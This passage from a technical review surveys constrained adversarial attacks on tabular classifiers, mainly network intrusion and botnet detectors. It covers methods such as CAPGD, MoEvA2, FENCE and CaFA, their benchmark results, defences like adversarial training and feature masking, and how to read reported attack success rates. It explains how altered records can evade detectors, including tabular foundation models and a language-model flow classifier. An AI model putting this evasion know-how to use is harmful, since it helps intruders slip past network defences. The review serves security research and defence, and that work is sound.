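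After 1,000 generations of search, TabNet and RLN detect nothing and VIME almost nothing, yet all five detectors look completely robust when tested with CAPGD alone. Running the gradient stage for 100 steps instead of ten did not change the results. A gradient attack that fails on constrained data does not show that the model is robust, because the attack may be unable to find the valid records that would fool it. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which gives image researchers some protection against a similar mistake.

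A failed search is better evidence of robustness, but still not proof. RLN looked safe after 100 generations and detected nothing after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG held up throughout, although TabTransformer fell to 86.5% when the budget was ten times larger and the search ran for 100 generations. They may be robust, or a search that nobody has run yet may defeat them. These figures aren't directly comparable with MoEvA2's earlier 100%, which came from a different network and a budget eight times as large.

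### A benchmark of more than 200 models

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduces TabularBench, a tabular-data equivalent of RobustBench, which image researchers use to compare defences. The benchmark uses CAA to test the same five designs on the four datasets above and on a set of malware files. It tests each design with and without adversarial training, and with or without synthetic training records from one of six methods.

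The benchmark also compares attacks that account for the rules with attacks that ignore them. On CTU-13, an ordinarily trained TabNet has a robust accuracy of 96.1% under an attack that ignores the rules and 0% under one that accounts for them. For VIME, the figures are 95.1% and 40.8%. The attack that ignores the rules looks harmless because the benchmark counts its invalid outputs as failures. Grini and colleagues had taken a similar drop in attack success after filtering as a sign that the rules protect the model. TabNet's result shows that this drop can occur even when the detector misses everything once the attack respects the rules.

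Extra training data had unpredictable effects on CTU-13. Synthetic records from a generator called WGAN raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 0% to 95.1% but lowered VIME's from 40.8% to 22.9%. Adversarial training raised VIME's robust accuracy to 94.0% but left TabNet detecting only 0.2% of botnet records even without an attack.

Robust accuracy can also make a poor detector look good, because the benchmark attacks only one class. VIME trained with records from another generator, CTGAN, scores 100% on CTU-13 because it classifies nearly everything as botnet traffic, and fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. Simonetto and colleagues leave such models out of their main comparison but include them in the detailed results.

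The standard test runs MoEvA2 for only 100 generations to keep a comparison of this size practical. With so short a search, RLN has a robust accuracy of 94.1% on CTU-13 in the benchmark, although an earlier search ten times as long had reduced it to zero. Simonetto and colleagues describe all the malware models as completely robust, but 100 generations may also be too few to search the 24,222 features in those records. In the team's first paper, MoEvA2 fooled a random forest on 39.3% of malware files with the same number of features, though the benchmark tests neural networks, which are a different kind of model.

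### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of classifier, are large networks trained in advance on synthetic tables. The user supplies labelled example rows, called the context, along with the rows to classify, and the model needs no further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. They left out CTU-13 because its 756 features exceed the models' limit of 500, so the study has no result for network traffic.

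Djilani and colleagues give further examples of how much a gradient attack can miss. On phishing pages, TabICL had a robust accuracy of 82.9% under the gradient attack CAPGD but 20.2% under CAA. The gap was larger for a defence that replaces rows of the context with adversarial examples. When those examples were made with CAPGD, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy under CAPGD rose from 47.6% to 94.7%, close to its accuracy with no attack, but its robust accuracy under CAA rose only from 25.2% to 25.9%. A team that tested this defence only with CAPGD would have thought the problem nearly solved. Making the examples with CAA instead raised robust accuracy under CAA to 69.4%.

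Both foundation models were also vulnerable to adversarial examples made for other models. On the credit data, examples built against VIME reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks brought them. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a foundation model without computing its gradients.

### Refining records with a diffusion model

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) returns to using gradients, combining PGD with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. The method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a few noise-removal steps, which bring the record closer to the training data. After each noise-removal step, it also moves the record in the direction that most quickly reduces rule violations.

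CARDIFF adds up the squared violations of all the rules. For the running example's product rule alone, the total would be (mean × packets − bytes)², or 9,125² for the perturbed record. Like C-PGD's penalty, this function is not convex, so CARDIFF relies on the diffusion model to keep the record away from false minima as it uses the function's gradient. In a two-dimensional demonstration, this worked from some starting points but failed from others that were too far from the data.

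The attack experiment used only credit data, with six rules:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Total squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF came much closer to satisfying the rules than the other attacks, but its average violation was still 1.8, and a valid record needs a violation of zero. The accuracy figures apparently count every misclassified record as a success, even invalid ones. Otherwise, plain PGD could hardly have lowered accuracy so far, since it produced no valid credit records in the Luxembourg team's first experiments. CAPGD's violation is surprisingly high for an attack that repairs its records at every step.

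Dogoulis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs smooth rules. The product rule is smooth, because a small change in the mean, the packet count or the bytes changes the violation only slightly. A list of services allowed for each protocol is not smooth, and neither is the requirement that a SYN count be a whole number. Those rules would need some other treatment, such as a smooth approximation or a separate projection, and the researchers warn that either would introduce errors.

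## Updating linked features and projecting onto the rules

The Luxembourg attacks and CARDIFF let a record break the rules and then push it back towards following them. Other attacks prevent many violations by changing a few columns and calculating the columns that depend on them. A third approach uses a solver after the attack has finished to adjust the record so that it satisfies the rules.

Most of these methods extend image attacks. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers and found 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data, 13 of them adapted from image attacks. They conclude that small changes to existing attacks may often be enough, but categorical features and complex links between features tend to need special methods. Some of the reviewers belong to the Luxembourg team, and the review classifies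 that team's own attacks.

### Masks and equations

The simplest way to keep a record consistent is to freeze some columns and recompute others. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han et al., 2024) uses three operations. A mask prevents changes to columns where a change could break the protocol or stop the attack from working. Clipping keeps the other columns within the range seen for that type of attack. An equation constraint recalculates dependent columns, for example the mean payload size from the total payload and the packet count.

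In the running example, a mask could freeze the protocol, the SYN count, and the smallest and largest packet sizes. PGD could still change the flow to 15 packets and 1,000 bytes, and the equation for mean packet size would then give 66.7 bytes. The mask prevents the fractional protocol, and the equation corrects the contradictory mean. But the largest packet is still frozen at 1,500 bytes, which is more than the whole flow. The rule that a packet can't be larger than its flow is an inequality, so an equation can't enforce it.

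The features that Zhang and colleagues prefer to change in this attack have the same problem. They look for features that matter to the model's accuracy and also make it easy to fool. For botnet traffic, these include the flow's duration and the total time between packets sent in the forward direction. This total can't exceed the duration, but neither value determines the other, so no equation links them.

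The attack trains several substitute models, including tree-based ones that have no gradient, and never queries the target detector. It estimates a gradient by measuring how small random changes to the input affect the substitutes' output. As printed, the algorithm makes this estimate before recomputing the dependent columns, so the estimate omits the effect that adding bytes has on the output by changing the mean.

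The attack fooled the target models more than 70% of the time on average, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the records obeyed the rules. In another test, on the team's laboratory network, detection rates for four kinds of attack fell from 92–98% to 5–16%. The captured traffic was real, but the attack changed the features extracted from it. Zhang and colleagues state that their method doesn't modify packets, and they treat generating real adversarial traffic as a separate research topic.

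### Moving a family of features together

FENCE, the attack by Chernikova and Oprea, handles more kinds of rules by sorting linked features into *families*. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every feature the attacker can change, and choose the feature with the largest gradient.
2. Find that feature's family. If it has none, take an ordinary gradient step and apply the norm projection.
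3. If it has a family, change one member, called the representative, according to its gradient. Then recalculate the other members.
4. If the record is now further from the original than the l_2 budget allows, halve the change to the representative and recalculate again.

The attack repeats these steps until the model classifies the record as benign or a limit on iterations is reached.

Chernikova and Oprea illustrate the rules with four features that must sum to 1. The values (0.20, 0.13, 0.33, 0.34) satisfy this, but (0.50, 0.13, 0.33, 0.40) sum to 1.36. The paper doesn't give its update for sums, but one option is to shrink the other features in proportion. If the attack raises the first feature to 0.50, the other three must fall from a total of 0.80 to 0.50, which gives about (0.50, 0.08, 0.21, 0.21). This change has an l_2 norm of about 0.35. With a budget of 0.20, the attack would halve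 the change to each feature and arrive at about (0.35, 0.11, 0.27, 0.28). The halved change has a norm of about 0.18, and the exact values still sum to 1.

For totals, minimums and maximums, FENCE calculates how each value would change if the sender added traffic. With the extra 100-byte packet from the earlier example, it would update the total and the count, then divide the total by the count to get the mean. The minimum would stay at 40 bytes and the maximum at 1,500, because 100 falls between them. The updated features are consistent with each other because they all describe the same added packet.

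A consistent change can still work against the attack. FENCE updates the representative feature using only that feature's partial derivative, which leaves out the effect of the recalculated features. In the running example, the byte count had a partial derivative of −1, but the full derivative calculated earlier was about +2.3 because the mean changed with it. If bytes were the representative, FENCE's update as printed would lower them. The record would stay valid, but the loss would fall instead of rising. The halving step checks only the distance, so it wouldn't detect this.

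### The botnet experiment

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on three CTU-13 recordings of the Neris botnet. They trained on two and attacked records from the third. The attacker could add traffic but not remove any. One comparison attack, Baseline 1, chose features at random. Baseline 2 also chose the size of each change at random.

With one row per connection, the attacker could change only the bytes sent, the packets sent and the duration. FENCE succeeded 100% of the time within an l_2 distance of 2, compared with 73% for Baseline 2. This detector was already weak, with an F1 score of 0.70 (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). Its failure under FENCE is not very informative, because mostly random additions fooled it so often.

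The version with 756 features per minute of traffic is a better test. Its detector had an F1 score of 0.97 and recognised 397 of the 407 botnet records used for the attack. The attacker could change 432 features, all describing sent traffic. FENCE succeeded 99% of the time at a distance of 16, while both baselines did poorly.

The attack did most of its damage between distances of 8 and 12. The AUC, which is the probability that a random botnet record gets a higher malicious score than a random benign one, fell from 0.98 without an attack to 0.93 at a distance of 8, 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. At 12, the detector usually gave the benign record the higher score. The attack changed the traffic on at most three ports on average. Beyond a distance of 12 it changed only one port, and a single large addition there was enough.

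### Repair during the attack or afterwards

The same paper tests whether someone could run an image attack and correct its output at the end. The target was a different model that identifies malicious web domains from a company's proxy logs. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the model 98% of the time at a distance of 20, but the records it produced were impossible. One described 233.56 connections from a single address, yet an average of 59.94 connections per address.

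When the dependent features were recomputed only after the attack, two of 412 records succeeded. FENCE, which updated them during the attack, succeeded on 98.3%. The Luxembourg team's solver had failed similarly on CTU-13, where every PGD record it repaired was valid but none fooled the detector.

Baseline 1 also did well on the domain model, with 91.7% success, even though it chose features at random. Keeping linked features consistent during the search seems to have mattered more there than choosing the feature with the largest gradient.

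One successful record raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and say that a user can freeze the feature.

### What people must specify by hand

FENCE is a general procedure, but its guarantee depends on four components that the user must supply for each application: the objective, the families and their representatives, the update rules, and a way to convert the finished record back into raw data. The update rules for common relationships can be reused across applications.

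For the botnet detector, each of 17 ports had its own family of linked features, with packets sent as the representative. The team specified which protocols each port allows and how many connections to add at a time, and took the permitted ranges from the data. They also tied duration to the number of packets, because Zeek, which logs the connections, closes those that stay idle too long.

A mistake in any of these would carry over into every adversarial example. FENCE's supported rules also don't include one for whole numbers, so a family can be consistent and still contain a fractional packet count. The paper's botnet example does have whole numbers, and it consists of added log entries, which are closer to traffic than a bare feature vector. But the paper doesn't report sending the traffic those entries describe.

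### A different step for each type of column

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this manual work. It learns rules from data, runs a modified PGD called TabPGD, and then uses a solver to project the result onto those rules. A person still has to specify each column's type and permitted values.

TabPGD scales its steps to each column's range. It leaves continuous values unchanged and rounds whole-number columns. For a categorical column, it adds up each option's gradients from all the steps so far and switches completely to the option with the largest sum, so a record always has a single protocol, not a mix such as 95% TCP and 5% UDP.

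The size limit applies to the numerical columns. With δ_i as the change to column i and R_i as the column's range, the distance is:

max |δ_i| / R_i

On min-max scaled data, this is the ordinary l_∞ norm. The experiments used a budget of 1/30, which in the running example would allow a change of 3 packets, 3,333 bytes or 3.3 seconds. The SYN count couldn't change, because a single packet is a tenth of its range and would exceed the budget. Switching from TCP to UDP would add nothing to the distance, since the formula leaves out categories.

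An optional second stage, CWL0, limits how many columns change. It runs TabPGD repeatedly, and after each run it freezes the column that contributed least to the attack, an idea taken from Carlini and Wagner's l_0 attack. This cut the number of changed columns by up to half. Ben-Tov and colleagues introduced it to reduce the attacker's effort, but it also left more records valid, probably because the unchanged columns keep their original relationships to one another.

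### Rules that compare two records

The learned rules are *denial constraints*, which list comparisons that can't all be true of the same two records. For flow data, a rule could forbid any record from having more packets, fewer bytes and a higher mean packet size than another. The PGD output in the running example breaks this rule because it has 15 packets where the original has 10, 1,000 bytes instead of 6,000, and a mean packet size of 675 bytes instead of 600.

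This rule doesn't specify the exact mean. A record with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and an impossible mean of 615 bytes would pass if the comparison record had 20 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 300. Whether a rule catches an error therefore depends on which real record it uses for comparison.

The mining program keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, so one malformed record can't eliminate a useful rule. Valiant's algorithm, which Sheatsley and colleagues used, deletes a rule after a single exception.

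Ben-Tov and colleagues tested both kinds of rules on bank customer records. They measured how many real records satisfied every rule and how many deliberately broken records failed at least one.

| Rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
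| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The chosen set has the best balance, but it rejects more than one in ten real customers. On the other two datasets, it rejects 4.6% of web pages and 15.3% of income records.

The broken records violated a set of four hand-written rules, some of which describe what is typical rather than what must be true. One requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old, so a married 40-year-old student would count as broken data. A statistical rule for traffic can likewise reject an unusual but genuine flow.

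The choice of rules greatly affected the attack's measured success. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded against the same model on about 78% of records under a weak set of rules, but on only about 30% under a set close to the chosen one.

### CaFA's results

The three datasets cover phishing pages, bank marketing and personal income, not network traffic. The table gives the percentage of records that both fooled a neural network and obeyed the mined rules.

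| Attack | Phishing pages | Bank marketing | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| PGD, then the solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| C-PGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| TabPGD | 19.3 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 47.4 | 16.0 | 20.4 |
| TabPGD, then the solver | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then the solver | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

The solver helped TabPGD far more than it helped PGD. It is designed to alter as few features as possible, starting with those that satisfy the fewest rules, so a record already close to valid keeps more of its adversarial change. Repairing a record after the attack can evidently work if the attack handles feature types and scales properly. Repair almost always failed in FENCE's comparison, but the attack used there changed nearly every feature.

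CaFA also casts doubt on an earlier claim that learned rules protect a model. Sheatsley and colleagues had reported that attacks on phishing data succeeded at most 60% of the time under rules learned with Valiant's algorithm. With the same type of rules, CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time, and even PGD reached 67.1% after tuning. Some of the robustness in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from weak attacks.

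Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested whether feature changes could become real web pages. They took 11 recent phishing sites and tried to edit each page by hand to match CaFA's output. Six of the 11 edited pages evaded the model. However, adding the mined rules brought no improvement over TabPGD with CWL0 alone, because the rules missed subtle relationships between different proportions of links. The sample is small, but the result is direct evidence that obeying more learned rules doesn't necessarily make a record more realizable.

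Researchers still use CaFA as a standard test. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses it on the same three datasets and describes it as an attack that "ensures input validity". That description is too strong for the mined rules. In CaFA's own experiments without CWL0, 11.5% of phishing records, 43.3% of bank records and 46.0% of income records violated at least one rule after the solver ran. The success rates above exclude these records.

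### Generative networks

Other researchers have used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other. Here, a *generator* produces altered records, and a *discriminator* is trained to tell them from real ones. Of the 14 attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review that train a model to produce adversarial examples, 12 use GANs. In the only direct comparison they found, most GAN-based methods did worse than the best gradient or search attacks.

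Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022) added rules to this approach in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*. NIDSGAN freezes one-hot columns and any features that the protocol or type of attack fixes, then clips the rest to the range for that type of attack. On NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017, its average success rate was 99% with the detector's training data, 85% without it, and 70% with very few example flows. Reaching 80% success required perturbations twice as large with these rules as without them. Zhang's team later used the same rules and added equations.

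Masks and ranges don't ensure that a mean equals its total divided by its count, although Zolbayar and colleagues call the resulting flows highly realistic. A discriminator may learn roughly what such records look like without enforcing that relationship exactly. The paper leaves replaying the flows as real traffic to future work.

### The methods compared

In this table, "parameters" means white-box access to the model. An output counts as valid if it satisfies the rules the method uses, which may be far fewer than the rules real traffic obeys.

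| Method | Access needed | Rules supported | Main cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Parameters | Ranges, through clipping | One gradient per step | Usually invalid on linked features |
| CSP with DPLL | Parameters and sample data | Logical rules learned from data | Learning time grows exponentially with the number of features | Valid if the repair succeeds |
| C-PGD and CAPGD | Parameters | Formulas written by hand | Writing the rules; one gradient per step | Valid in some cases; no traffic built |
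| MoEvA2 | Output probabilities | Formulas written by hand, including non-smooth ones | Writing the rules; hundreds of generations of search | Valid if the search succeeds; no traffic built |
| Zhang and colleagues | Some training data and features | Frozen columns, ranges and equations | Training several substitute models | Obeys those rules; no traffic built |
| FENCE | Parameters | Ranges, ratios, one-hot columns, sums, quotients and ordering | Writing families and updates for each application | Valid; log entries but no traffic |
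| CaFA | Parameters and sample data | Column types and mined comparisons | Mining rules; several solver runs per record | Valid if the solver succeeds; six phishing pages built by hand |
| NIDSGAN | Training data, or example flows labelled by the detector | Frozen columns and ranges | More than an hour of training | Obeys those rules; no traffic built |
| Han and colleagues' packet search | Knowledge of the features | All extractor rules, because the features come from packets | Extracting features for every candidate | Realizable on a simulated network |

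## What invalid examples mean for testing and hardening detectors

Of the methods in the table, only Han and colleagues' packet search produced traffic that was tested on a network, and that network was simulated. Most published success rates are for edited feature values, and they can mislead in either direction.

Counting invalid records as successful attacks makes a detector look weaker than it is. Nearly all the evasions that Espindola and colleagues achieved by changing volume features with PGD relied on invalid records. Treating a failed PGD attack as a sign of safety overstates a detector's robustness, as happened with the CTU-13 models that withstood a gradient attack but not a longer gradient-free search.

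Correcting the first error can lead to the second. Suppose PGD turns 1,000 attack records into 1,000 impossible ones. Discarding them lowers the success rate to zero, but the detector still hasn't been tested on any altered record that could exist. A paper that reports that zero as robustness makes the opposite error, because the test didn't measure robustness.

### Is evasion practical at all?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) doubt that these attacks matter outside the laboratory. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, they argue that an outsider would have to meet too many conditions at once. Their attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into what it requires, has two branches. In one, the attacker edits the feature vector, which an outsider can't reach. In the other, the attacker alters packets. An outsider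 can do this, but the connection must still work, the attack must still do harm, and the attacker must know which features the detector uses and how it processes them.

Outsiders can't normally see a detector's verdicts either, so they can't learn by querying it. Anyone with enough access to collect verdicts could try changes until one worked, without needing gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy also cite earlier work in which Apruzzese and colleagues could not find a real attacker who computed gradients.

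The paper is more cautious than its title. It accepts that three approaches have some practical promise but identifies a problem with each. An attacker can add random padding without knowing anything about the model, but the padding affects some models more than others and can make the traffic easier to detect. An attacker can also try to infer the detector's behaviour from response times or processor load, but these also depend on how busy the network is, and monitoring them for long increases the risk of discovery. A third option is to train a substitute model, although the published example assumed access to half of the target's training data.

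*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), however, argues that attackers have "considerable flexibility in modifying their traffic patterns". Experiments by Verkerken and colleagues support this. They defeated most of their models by changing one setting of a password-guessing program, without using gradients or any knowledge of the features.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The argument that these attacks are impractical is strong for an outside attacker who wants to follow a gradient, but much weaker for one who only wants to avoid detection. The second attacker can try changing a program's settings, which may not work but takes little effort.

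elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining weakens gradient attacks. They trained two neural networks and a support vector machine on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017, then retrained each one daily on a random sample of all the data so far. FGSM, its repeated form and PGD did serious damage to the models whose gradients they used. Against models retrained one day later, the same gradients were far less effective, and every detector was back above 90% accuracy. Performance remained stable after a second retraining, although the training data never included adversarial examples.

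The experiment covered only three days, so each day's data was a large part of the training pool. A detector with a year of history would probably change much less overnight, and old gradients might remain useful for longer. The attacks also edited features directly, so the test shows that unconstrained perturbations become less effective over time, but not how long a change in the sender's behaviour would keep working.

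### Training on examples that could not exist

Adversarial training needs many examples, and valid ones are slow to make. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds to make a botnet record with PGD and 0.95 seconds with FENCE, which updates linked features together. For malware, an invalid example took 0.002 seconds and a valid one took 45. If invalid examples worked for training, defenders could save most of that time.

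The team tested this on three tasks. For each task, they trained some copies of a model on unrealistic examples that took little compute to generate and others on realistic examples, then attacked all of them with a realistic attack. The botnet task used the CTU-13 dataset, with PGD as the unrealistic attack and FENCE as the realistic one. For text, the unrealistic attack scrambled letters and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For malware, PGD edited features, while the realistic attack, AIMED, altered the program files and checked that they still ran.

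| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Text, film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, news | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

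The figures show robust accuracy under the realistic attack (for text, the synonym attack used in training). PGD training protected the botnet detectors completely or almost completely (the paper gives the figure as 99.70% elsewhere). It also harmed ordinary detection less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD and to 0.72 with FENCE. The Rbot result is weaker evidence than it seems, because that detector's AUC was only 0.64 before any attack.

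Training on the unrealistic examples gave only part of the protection on text and almost none on malware. Generating four times as many examples didn't help. MoEvA2's malware examples satisfied every written constraint, but training on them still left robust accuracy slightly lower, at 75.8%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the changes that the two kinds of attack make. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On the botnet data, the similarity between PGD and FENCE was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from port 443. On malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED made far larger changes. The researchers conclude that unrealistic examples help if they change the same features as realistic ones, in the same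 direction and by about the same amount.

This fits the malware result better than the text result. The two text attacks had similarities of 0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets where the team measured them, as high as on Neris and Virut, but the protection was only partial. On Neris, FENCE also moved records about four times as far as PGD did, so it is hard to call the two attacks similar. Defenders therefore can't yet use these measurements to predict whether examples that take little compute to generate will be enough to harden a detector.

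The perfect botnet scores also come from a single gradient-based attack that edits features, and the study didn't run a gradient-free search on its hardened botnet detectors.

Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, examined the harder case of changes made before feature extraction. They tested whether FGSM is suitable for hardening a detector, using one attack on features and one on the traffic itself, with normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled testbed. They conclude that training on perturbed features is questionable, and more so when the attacker changes the traffic. This doesn't contradict the botnet result, because FENCE never changes traffic. FGSM is also weaker than PGD, and the testbed covered only one class of attack, so the effect of PGD training on altered traffic remains open.

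### Rejecting records that break the rules

A defender can also use the rules directly by rejecting any record that violates them. In the botnet experiment, this check would have stopped every PGD example, because all of them violated the CTU-13 rules. The FENCE examples all obeyed the rules, so they would still have reached the model.

Checks of this kind cannot stop valid examples. Ntako Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *CPAD*, built an attack that changes only the features they consider perturbable, starting with the most influential. It then projects the result back to satisfy the permitted range and constraints. The resulting records still evaded a deep network on brute-force, bot and two kinds of denial-of-service traffic.

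More fundamentally, the check can never catch someone who only sends traffic, because a working extractor always computes a mean that matches the total and the count. Arithmetic rules can catch a fault in the extractor or someone who tampers with records after extraction, but an intruder who can edit the records probably has easier ways to silence an alert.

Learned rules can reject real traffic, but some of what they reject is harmless. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from NSL-KDD rejected 1.7% of genuine test records. At that rate, a network with a million flows a day would see 17,000 rejections a day. Rule checks seem more useful in research, for identifying which of an attack's successes to discount.

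### Preferring features that a sender can hardly alter

The other defensive use of constraints is to stop relying on features that are easy to manipulate. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, rate each feature from 0 (very hard to alter without breaking the attack or the connection) to 1 (easy). The score combines five components:

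| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Role in the connection | 0 for protocols, critical addresses and ports, services and states; otherwise 1 |
| Number of possible values | 0.5 for two values, rising to 1 for 255 or more; 0 if there is only one |
| Correlated features | 0.5 + 0.5 / 2^c, where c is the number of features strongly correlated with this one |
| Access | 1 if the sender can change it directly or through a closely linked feature; 0.5 if only through several features; 0 if not at all |
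| Dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for means, standard deviations and similar statistics; otherwise 1 |

The score is the geometric mean of the five values:

PS = (s₁ · s₂ · s₃ · s₄ · s₅)^(1/5)

If any component is zero, the score is zero and the feature is in the "low" class. Scores of at least 0.87 are "high", because a feature with one component of 0.5 and the other four at 1 scores 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.87. In the running example, suppose that the mean packet size correlates strongly with two other features. Its third component is then 0.625 and its fifth is 0.5, so it scores about 0.79 and is in the "medium" class. The packet count, with the same number of correlated features but no dependence on the whole flow, would score 0.91.

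The low class contains 25 of UNSW-NB15's 47 features and 38 of the 88 in a corrected version of the 2018 dataset. A defender can train a detector on these features alone, or keep the existing detector and replace each other feature with a neutral value such as its average. Training on the low class alone hardly affected detection. A neural network's F1 score on UNSW-NB15 fell from 0.956 to 0.954.

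Masking features also reduced the success rate of every tested attack to zero. Without it, random padding of real packets fooled a support vector machine on 22.5% of TCP traffic and 39.4% of UDP traffic, and a convolutional network on 38.4% of UDP traffic. Two feature attacks that respected published constraints succeeded 19.8% and 59.7% of the time. Adversarial training cut those two rates to 0.8% and 3.9%, but unlike masking, it required generating adversarial examples, which took more than 40 minutes for each attack.

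Those zeros are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear. Padding mostly changes size features, which the defended detector ignores. The two feature attacks targeted the unmasked model and were not adapted to the defence. An attacker could still change the remaining features. Some of these describe the server's replies and can be scored as outside the sender's control, but in Verkerken and colleagues' experiment, changing a single setting greatly changed how many packets the server sent.

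An unchanged F1 score on the same dataset is also weak evidence that a detector can do without the discarded features. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* compared three reduced feature sets, the smallest of which left out nine suspect features. F1 was about 0.997 with all three on the original dataset but ranged from 0.03 to 0.81 on a second network.

The version that requires the least work masks features only when the detector is in use, and it can fail badly. The support vector machine's F1 score on captured malware traffic fell from 0.985 to 0.44, and it found only 31% of the malicious flows. Corrections that included adjusting its thresholds and masking values raised the F1 score for malicious traffic to 0.82.

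### How papers from 2026 describe their limits

Several recent studies still perturb features freely, and they differ in how clearly they explain what that means. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) attacked three models trained on about 985,000 flows of traffic from Internet of Things devices. The accuracy of a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under the smallest FGSM perturbation. The model they call a convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy, and they recommend convolutional networks for production use, although the layers they describe are all fully connected.

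The paper's method section describes such changes as ones an attacker "could plausibly implement while maintaining attack functionality", but its limitations section says that all FGSM and PGD attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". These statements contradict each other, and the second undermines the recommendation. The smallest budget was 0.01 standard deviations. For a packet count with a standard deviation of 20, that is a fifth of a packet, which rounding would remove. Some of the forest's collapse may therefore come from fractional values that would never occur in real traffic.

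*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* is more careful. It compares XGBoost, a classifier made of decision trees, with a language model that reads each flow record as text. The attack moves malicious records some fraction of the way towards the average benign record, under four rules:

- No feature may be negative.
- Packet and byte counts must be whole numbers.
- Retransmitted bytes can't exceed total bytes.
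- Categories such as the protocol stay fixed.

The attack can change 23 of the 29 features. When it moves them a fifth of the way, XGBoost's F1 score falls to 0.62, while the language model's stays at 0.97. The test set also includes unmodified benign traffic. Without it, a model that labels everything an attack would seem perfectly robust. Both models wrongly flag fewer than 1% of benign flows here, so the language model's score isn't due to flagging traffic indiscriminately. On a different network, however, the same language model wrongly flagged 78% of benign flows.

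The paper's results do not bound the detector's robustness in either direction. A real attacker may be unable to produce some of the altered flows, so the detector may do better than the test suggests. The paper gives this as its reason for calling the results "an upper bound on adversarial robustness", which is backwards, because it means the test may understate robustness. The test may also overstate it, since a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed.

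Nassiri et al. use an attack that ignores the rules of network traffic. They label its results "model-space vulnerability" and compare them with the effect of random noise of the same maximum size. At the smallest perturbation budget on CICIDS2017, the attack fooled the foundation model TabICL 35 percentage points more often than noise did. At the largest, the difference was 0.6 points. The high success rate at that budget therefore shows that almost any large perturbation makes the model misclassify, and is little evidence that the attack chooses perturbations well.

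### Reading a reported success rate

These cases suggest some questions to ask of any figure for attack success:

1. **Which rules did the researchers check?** A rate means little without the list of rules and an account of what happened to the records that failed.
2. **A percentage of what?** Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 attacks, and a perturbation hides 40 of those 80 while the other 20 stay hidden. Counting every miss gives 60%. elShehaby and Matrawy's stricter formula counts only the new misses but divides by all attempts, which gives 40%. Nassiri et al. attack only records that the model classified correctly, which would give 50%.
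3. **Could a sender make the change?** Editing features, editing a recording and sending new traffic are different tests, and only the last fully answers this question.
4. **Does the attack still do its job?** A flood slowed to the pace of web browsing may deserve its benign label.
5. **How well does random noise do?** If it succeeds almost as often, the gradient has contributed little.
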